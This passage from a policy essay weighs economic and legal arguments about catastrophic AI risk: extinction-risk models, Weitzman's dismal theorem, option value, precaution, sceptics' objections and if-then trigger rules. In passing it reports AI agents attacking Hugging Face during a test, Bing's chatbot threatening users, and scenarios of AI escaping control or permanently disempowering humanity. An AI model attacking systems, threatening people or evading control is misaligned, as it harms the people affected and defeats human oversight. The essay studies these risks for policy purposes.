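With a coefficient above 1, which most economists use, even unlimited consumption would not justify an 8% chance of extinction in the model. A much larger risk can be justified if AI also cures diseases. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. So two people who agree that the chance of extinction is 10% could still disagree about whether to build the technology if only one of them expects it to cure cancer.

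Jones left out the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he acknowledges it may be the best choice. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his table allows.

Growiec and Prettner divide the chance of "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, into steps. AI must become able to do all economically valuable work (p₁) and take over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals must then either conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or begin well and go wrong later in a way that people cannot correct (p₄):

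p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% chance, the total chance is about 19%. The paper then estimates the largest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year. This is about 1 in 100,000 with a coefficient of 2, which the paper describes as realistic, and 45% with a coefficient of 1.

The first of those answers results more from a modelling choice than from caution. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. With a coefficient of 2, they already have 99.998% of the wellbeing they could ever reach, so growth can add almost nothing. That coefficient also implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six, based on real choices. A coefficient of 1 implies 11 years, which is more believable.

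Even in that version, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With growth of 30% a year, people would then reach any given level of consumption only about seven years later than they otherwise would. This result is little help in deciding what a government should spend now, when growth is nowhere near 30%.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

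All these models use a single figure for the risk. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), asked what happens when people don't know how likely extreme outcomes are. His "dismal theorem" has three premises.

- Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, because the historical record is short. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be on a curve of known width. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
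- An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to a hundredth.
- Consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

To find how much an extra dollar in the future is worth on average, multiply its value in each outcome by the chance of that outcome, then add the results. Suppose consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth, a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth. These outcomes add 0.1, 1 and 10 to the average. If this pattern continues, each rarer outcome adds ten times as much as the last, and the sum grows without limit. With a thin tail, the chances would eventually shrink faster than the value of a dollar rises, and the sum would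 be finite. Weitzman proved that the uncertainty in his first premise makes the tail fat enough for the sum to be infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee one more dollar to that future.

Weitzman did not want anyone to take the infinite answer literally. He made it finite by limiting how bad an outcome could be, and found that it depended heavily on where he put the limit. He concluded that a cost-benefit study can be badly wrong if it concentrates on likely outcomes, because the result may depend on unlikely ones that nobody has measured.

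William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Somebody with such preferences would pay any price to avoid the tiniest chance of destitution, whereas real people accept small risks of death when they cross roads or board aircraft. The tail must also be very fat, and society must be unable to notice the danger and change course in time. Finally, the theorem would apply to many other dangers. Weitzman himself listed asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems as candidates. If each deserves unlimited spending, a government cannot use the theorem to divide its budget between them.

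Nordhaus was right that an infinite answer is useless to a finance ministry. His point about changing course is less reassuring for AI than for the climate. The climate warms over decades, whereas an AI system that escaped control might leave little time to react. The theorem works without an agreed probability of catastrophe, but it depends on an assumption about the shape of the probability distribution's tail, which is even harder to check. It is mainly useful as a warning against planning for the median forecast alone.

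### Holding back while the danger is unclear

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $100 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in irreversible harm. Releasing it now is worth $40 billion on average ($90 billion minus $50 billion), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose a one-year trial would reveal whether it is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 5%. Waiting is then worth $85.5 billion on average (90% of $95 billion), because the developer can abandon the technology if the trial shows it is unsafe. Economists call the $45.5 billion difference an option value.

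This argument holds only if people will learn something useful while they wait and a mistake would be hard to reverse. If the developer could withdraw the technology after only $10 billion of harm, releasing it now would be worth $89 billion and waiting would be a mistake. The argument depends less on the probability of harm. If the release is irreversible, waiting is better unless that probability is below about 1%, so someone who estimates it at 5% and someone who estimates it at 50% can agree on the trial.

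Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and some of the industries that have adopted it by then will be unable to go back. An industry should adopt it once

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

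where μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would reveal itself if so, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck. In their example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so an industry must set this year's gain against 0.5% of the lasting loss. The 20% is a guess, double the 10% median that they take from a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover harms short of extinction. Every quiet year is mildly good news. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls from 20% to about 8%.

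Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm would be one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every industry. On that path, only about 3% of industries adopt the technology in the first 20 years, and most of the rest adopt it in the next 20.

If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a few years' delay is small by comparison. These effects favor slower adoption only when the harm would exceed the technology's own output; otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

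Companies left to themselves would adopt a transformative technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm it may cause. A tax on each industry equal to the expected harm it ignores would correct this, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler alternative is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until it has a longer safety record, and let other industries choose whether to adopt it.

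The model assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans disputes this, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in *Economic Policy*. He argues that some harms, such as job losses, are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing down makes sense only if the rollout cannot be reversed. He is probably right about job losses, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so developers can discover at least some dangers before they release a model. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The case for a staged release is therefore stronger than the case for any particular length of delay.

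### Slow legislatures and hurried laws

Legislatures take years to write technical laws, and AI may change a great deal in that time. After a disaster, the public will probably demand a law at once, and legislators without a draft will write one in a hurry. They should therefore do some of the work beforehand.

The European Union's AI Act supports the first premise. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared while legislators were still negotiating. This history is a reason to start early, but also a sign that an early draft can go out of date.

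The evidence on hurried laws is mixed. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Roberta Romano argued that the law the US Congress passed within months of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals imposed several rules that existing research had found ineffective. But after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress made manufacturers show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and the requirement has lasted. Congress had been debating a drug bill since 1933, so it could add the new rule to an existing draft. Disasters can evidently produce good laws, especially when somebody has already done the groundwork.

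People are also bad at judging small chances. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey ran a laboratory insurance market. When a loss was unlikely, some participants offered nothing for cover, as if the chance were zero, and others offered far more than the expected loss. A public that behaves this way may ignore a danger for years and then overreact to it. Posner also argued that imagining something outside one's experience takes effort, and that politicians gain little from preventing a disaster that would probably strike after they leave office.

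Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) argues that market pressure won't make AI companies prepare for such harm, because they don't pay for harms spread across a whole society. A black swan is a rare event with enormous effects that hardly anyone saw coming. Kolt also argues that the regulation proposed at the time dealt mostly with immediate problems such as biased decisions. He wants legislators to plan for AI as they do for pandemics and financial crises, and offers five principles for "algorithmic preparedness". The final EU AI Act partly did this by adding duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

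Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that separate rules for AI in lending, medicine or cars would miss dangers that come from a powerful general-purpose model itself, so the law should also regulate how such models are developed. The incidents of 2026 strengthen their case, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had used them in a regulated industry.

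None of these arguments requires a numerical probability, so they are harder to refute, but they also cannot be used to determine how much preparation is enough. Similar arguments could be made about asteroids or solar storms, and a legislature cannot prepare thoroughly for everything.

### Preparation that costs little

Some measures have so few drawbacks that even a sceptic could support them. A reporting duty could require developers to tell a regulator about near misses, events that caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. These reports would also speed up the learning that the argument for waiting depends on. A legislature could also draft emergency powers in advance, setting out who may order a system shut down, on what evidence, and when the order expires. Such powers could be abused, so they have few drawbacks only if the limits on them are good. Legislators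 are more likely to write good limits before a crisis than during one.

Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Most insurers in the market have to take part. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same exercise for AI. In the 2026 terrorism scenario, attackers crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, and calculate how much they and the government would each pay. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion.

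The exercise suits a danger with unknown odds because the insurers estimate only what an event would cost if it happened. Carpenter and colleagues argue that describing a disaster in detail also suggests countermeasures, some of which a government can adopt immediately. They also expect insurers' habits of calculation to restrain wild speculation. But an insurer can only add up claims, so the method works for a failed power grid but not for extinction. Carpenter and colleagues admit that an AI disaster could spread from one system to another and grow far larger than a terrorist attack.

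The exercise is part of the federal terrorism insurance programme, which costs the government $4–7 million a year, not counting the time insurers spend on their answers. Suppose an AI version cost $7 million a year and led to precautions that would reduce a $240 billion loss by 1%, or $2.4 billion. If the precautions cost little, the exercise would pay for itself if the chance of such a loss were more than about 1 in 340 each year. For a loss ten times as large, the threshold would be about 1 in 3,400. As with cheap precautions under the Hand formula, people need only agree that the probability is above the threshold. A licensing system or a pause in development would cost far more, so its supporters have to return to the arguments about expected loss and irreversible harm.

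## Why might it be better to wait?

Asking insurers to imagine a disaster does little harm if the disaster never comes, but licensing AI developers or halting their work could prevent large benefits, including medical treatments that AI might have helped to discover. Sceptics of early action mostly object to restrictive measures of this kind, and many of them support the less restrictive ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known version of the sceptics' case.

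### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, rely on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because forecasters put the chance of extinction at 10% must therefore be able to justify that estimate. They consider three ways to do so and think all three fail.

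Induction means estimating a probability from similar past cases, known as a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether engineers can build a superintelligent system or whether they would lose control of it.

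Deduction means working out a probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on politics.

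That leaves personal judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's older tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against the AI experts' 3%, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can establish a track record for very rare events, which might otherwise show whom to believe. They imagine a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The cautious forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 in 100, yet the two would score almost the same on everyday questions. It would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

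Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if the true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1%, because about five of the events would then happen, while the cautious forecaster's answers would imply at least ten. So researchers could test whether someone exaggerates small risks. But skill at predicting rare floods or coups may not carry over to AI, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

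Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to set the estimates aside and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

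A government that sets the estimates aside still has to make a judgment. If it leaves developers alone, it is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, and it can't justify that belief with a reference class either. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about an event without precedent. They answer that whoever wants to limit freedom has to prove the need for it. This rule is reasonable for protecting individuals from the state, but it is less convincing when one company's freedom exposes everybody else to the danger.

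### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. This view creates the same problem as an infinite loss in the Hand formula. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

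The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more awkward version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), building on an idea of Yudkowsky's. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the reward. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest. A promise of $200 trillion then has an expected value of $200, so Pascal should pay if he goes by expected value. A legislature that reasoned this way would give its budget to whoever described the largest catastrophe.

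An old remedy is to treat chances below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignored. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

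Any threshold also gives different answers depending on how someone describes the risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe could consist of 1,000 separate routes, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Each route would fall below Buffon's threshold, so applying his rule would mean ignoring the whole danger. Repeated risks cause the same problem. A laboratory that ran a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster every day would stay below the threshold each day but have a 1.8% chance of disaster over a year.

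Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that no rule fully avoids the difficulty. They imagine a dying person who can exchange one more year of good life for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible. After 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. To avoid this, the person must either refuse a vastly better prize at some point because it is slightly less likely, or give up the idea that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

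Pascal's mugging applies less to AI than its popularity among sceptics suggests. Even the lowest expert estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, 0.08% by 2030, is eight times Buffon's threshold. In Jones's model, a 1% risk justified heavy spending even without counting future generations. A sceptic who calls the case for preparing a Pascal's mugging therefore first has to show that the published estimates are far too high. The comparison fits better when somebody defends a minor rule solely because it might reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

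### Sunstein on precaution

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, raised a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticized the strong precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate any activity that might seriously harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein argued that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning genetically modified crops avoids a possible ecological harm but may leave people hungry. Closing nuclear plants removes the risk of a meltdown but may lead utilities to burn more coal. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these dangers and overlook others.

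The dispute over pausing AI follows this pattern. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He quotes Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Both want to prevent a catastrophe, so general advice to be careful cannot settle whether to pause.

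Defenders of precaution reply that few laws adopt the strong version. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, for instance, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepted weak versions like this one and proposed two narrower principles.

For irreversible harm, Sunstein would have society pay extra to keep its options open. This option value favours a trial before an irreversible release. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he would sometimes allow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a technology will bring either $100 billion in benefits or a societal-scale loss, and a $5 billion safeguard would prevent the loss. Maximin favours the safeguard, and few people would object. But if the only safeguard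 is to abandon a technology that might have stopped a future pandemic, both options could end in catastrophe. Sunstein therefore limits maximin to cases where removing the worst outcome doesn't require too great a sacrifice or create comparable dangers. That supports secure test environments and emergency shutdown plans much more clearly than an indefinite pause.

### Resilience instead of prevention

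In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread as slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly raised productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. If AI also takes decades, governments will have time to notice most problems and respond.

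"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. It rejects nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that governments could enforce nonproliferation only with increasingly harsh measures, because the knowledge is already widespread and training a given model keeps getting cheaper.

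Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help however AI develops, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Whether to release open-weight models is a harder choice. These models give defenders better tools and reduce dependence on a few companies, but no one can recall one that proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to control. For now they cautiously favour openness, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

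In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms not yet observed, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access gains at most a few months. They argue that governments should use that time to help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software, and to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. They admit that this transition will not be smooth, and that restricting access may help in the short run.

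Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of machine-learning researchers that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He said he takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he called existential threats a valid worry and welcomed research on them, but still expected the effects of AI to take decades. The pair's list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 on early evidence, from only two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

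Narayanan's condition makes the argument depend partly on forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher as early as 2027, and such a system could begin the kind of self-improvement he describes. A government that chooses resilience over prevention is therefore partly betting that this forecast is wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that AI's later effects need not arrive gradually even if its first ones do.

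Resilience has other weaknesses. It can help a country recover from a failed power grid but not from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. Resilience also depends on agencies, legislators and local bodies working together for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US federal government is bad at this. A country that rejected restrictions for the sake of resilience could fail to build that resilience and have no restrictions to fall back on.

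### What early rules can cost

A legislature that acts early may regulate the wrong thing, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act showed. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example. A law that labels all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk covers harmless software that reads scanned forms along with software that rejects applicants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, recommends provisional rules that officials revise as they learn, with firm limits only where harm would be irreversible.

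American controls on encryption in the 1990s are a well-documented precedent. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a secret way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his own encryption software. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But some of the damage lasted longer than the rules did. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys that the export rules had encouraged, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

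The precedent supports caution about technical mandates, but it also shows that a government can reverse a bad rule, while releasing a dangerous model may be irreversible. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that emergency powers over AI could become permanent, because each new technology with dangerous uses would give officials a reason to keep them.

Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. After Amodei and Altman called for slower progress in September 2026, National Review wrote that it was suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. A large developer can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can. If licensing left fewer models on the market, a flaw in any one of them would reach more users, which would increase the accumulation risk that insurers already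 fear.

A legislature can reduce this problem by exempting developers whose models fall below a stated cost or amount of computing power. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. But they point out that if a rule only requires developers to register their models, a mistake means little more than unnecessary paperwork. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if it determined which models a company could sell.

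Delay can also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve that number, as in one of Jones's examples, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should therefore reject the delay. At 10%, they should accept it if a year's work would remove more than a twenty-fifth of the risk. Halving the death rate is an optimistic assumption, and if AI saved fewer lives, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. These deaths are a reason to avoid pauses but hardly a reason to avoid reporting duties, which need not slow development.

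Finally, remote dangers may distract legislators from present ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic scenarios. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, their scepticism does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Some evidence counts against the worry about distraction. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. However, a legislature has limited time for debates and drafting, and a survey of the public cannot show how legislators would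 use that time.

### When a demand for evidence prevents evidence

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers similarly argued that year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt measures that commit them heavily.

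Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is predictably incomplete because companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions, which encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth ended in an explosion.

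Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States and Britain one each.

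Liability gives companies another reason to keep quiet about risks. Lawyers advise engineers not to write down dangers, because an injured person's lawyer may later obtain the document and show it to a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld a large award against Ford after jurors learned that the company had known about weaknesses in the Pinto's fuel system. If every developer had to document its risks, the least careful one could no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a court could compare its precautions with those of its competitors.

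Casper and colleagues' main precedent against waiting is the history of tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" that smoking was harmful. Congress settled for a warning label, and cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until 1971. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

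The comparison between tobacco and AI is imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. Sceptics of AI extinction can reasonably say that there is no such evidence for them to dispute. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. This is a reason to examine the article's argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

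Developers might object that 15 new duties would be a burden, or that the information would lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. If the information did persuade legislators to pass stricter laws, that would be evidence-based policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to adopt policies that produce evidence, so the two sides disagree much less about reporting than about licences, bans and pauses.

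The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by some 30 governments, calls the broader problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm, especially if AI improves in sudden leaps. Process regulation helps most when a danger grows slowly enough to appear in incident reports before it becomes catastrophic. For faster dangers, the report describes requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. A regulator would then have to decide how much proof is enough, which again means judging a risk that nobody can measure well.

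## Can laws and contracts be written now for events that may never come?

Legislators who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what should happen if it appears. They can write a trigger rule, a duty that takes effect only when a stated event happens or a stated threshold is reached. Legislators who think the event will never happen give up little by agreeing to protection that their colleagues expect to need soon. Private contracts can work the same way. For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a trigger that depended on the arrival of human-level AI.

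A trigger rule has four parts: the event, the person or body that certifies it, the duty that follows and an expiry date. The choice of certifier matters as much as the wording of the event, because a company that would have to stop selling a product has a reason to deny that the event has happened, and one that would be released from a debt has a reason to announce it early.

### An example: advice on building weapons

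Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worked through one such rule in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment requires a developer to have safeguards Y in place if its AI model has capability X, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. In his example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the "tripwire" if it gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

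The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting this help. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not even store the model.

Suppose a legislature enacts this, names a government testing agency as the certifier and sets the law to expire after five years. The agency can't ask novices to make real weapons, so it asks 40 of them to make something harmless that takes similar skills. If at least four succeed, the duty takes effect.

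The trigger could fire too early, forcing a developer to restrict a model that is not yet dangerous. A model that gives novices a 5% chance of success would produce four or more successes by luck in about one trial in seven. The harmless task might also be easier than the real one, or the model might have memorised the answers from its training data.

It could also fire too late. A model that gives novices a 15% chance would produce fewer than four successes in about one trial in eight. Testers might not find the prompts or tools that bring out everything the model can do. The trial also takes time. If the novices need six months and the developer needs four more to secure its computers, thieves have had ten months to steal a dangerous model. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the capability is near. But a larger buffer also means more false alarms, which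 are tolerable if the duty is to improve security but expensive if it is to halt development. The legislature has to choose which mistake it prefers.

Finally, the danger might arrive without meeting the law's trigger. A developer in another country could build the model. An AI agent might order the materials and run the laboratory equipment itself, so no novice would need advice. The agency might lose its budget, or the capability might appear in the sixth year, after the law had expired.

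In practice most developers use cheaper tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be able to help with a weapon. Karnofsky calls work on if-then commitments "experimenting and prototyping" and admits that today's tripwires could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also thinks voluntary commitments won't be enough in the long run.

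The wording of the event can cause disputes even without a test. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI model that appears to deceive people. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. A developer could reply that nobody agreed to those triggers and that "appears to deceive" is too vague to bind anyone. This is a good reason to agree on precise wording while the event still seems remote.

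### Laws that follow AI's measured effects

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now for several possible futures, which would take effect depending on what happens. If jobs disappear, one set of laws would bring extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grows, another would improve sick leave and cut subsidies for companies. Some rules would work on a sliding scale, with taxes on the wealthy rising as incomes become more unequal. Developers would know in advance which rules to expect, and few of those rules would apply immediately.

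American unemployment insurance already works partly like this. Since 1970, a federal programme has paid extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. Under its main formula, the rate among insured workers must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years. The extra benefits were about to stop in many states even though the jobs had not come back, so in December 2010 Congress had to amend the automatic rule to let states look back three years instead.

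Such a formula is convenient because nobody has to prove what caused the job losses, but an ordinary recession would also trigger it. That hardly matters if the duty is to pay benefits to people without work, but the formula would be a poor basis for a special tax on AI developers.

Measured effects are also a bad trigger for sudden disasters, because the first measurable effect may be the disaster itself. Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes, while harm that builds up over many small incidents may be better handled by reacting to it. A legislature could therefore use employment figures to trigger laws on job losses and capability tests to trigger laws on weapons. Skladany also wants some capability triggers. He suggests a future ban on connecting AI models that design biological agents to robots that make them, though he does not say at what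 point it should start. He considers the companies' own if-then pledges insufficient because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough.

### Preparing to regulate later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments know too little to write most of these duties yet. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later, which applies the economic idea of option value to the state. Their proposals include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model weights and far more technical staff.

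The burden on companies could be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. But they also think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on such preparation, since even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would be worth it. That argument would justify almost any project with a plausible link to AI. Their individual measures are easier to defend, since most would be worthwhile on modest assumptions.

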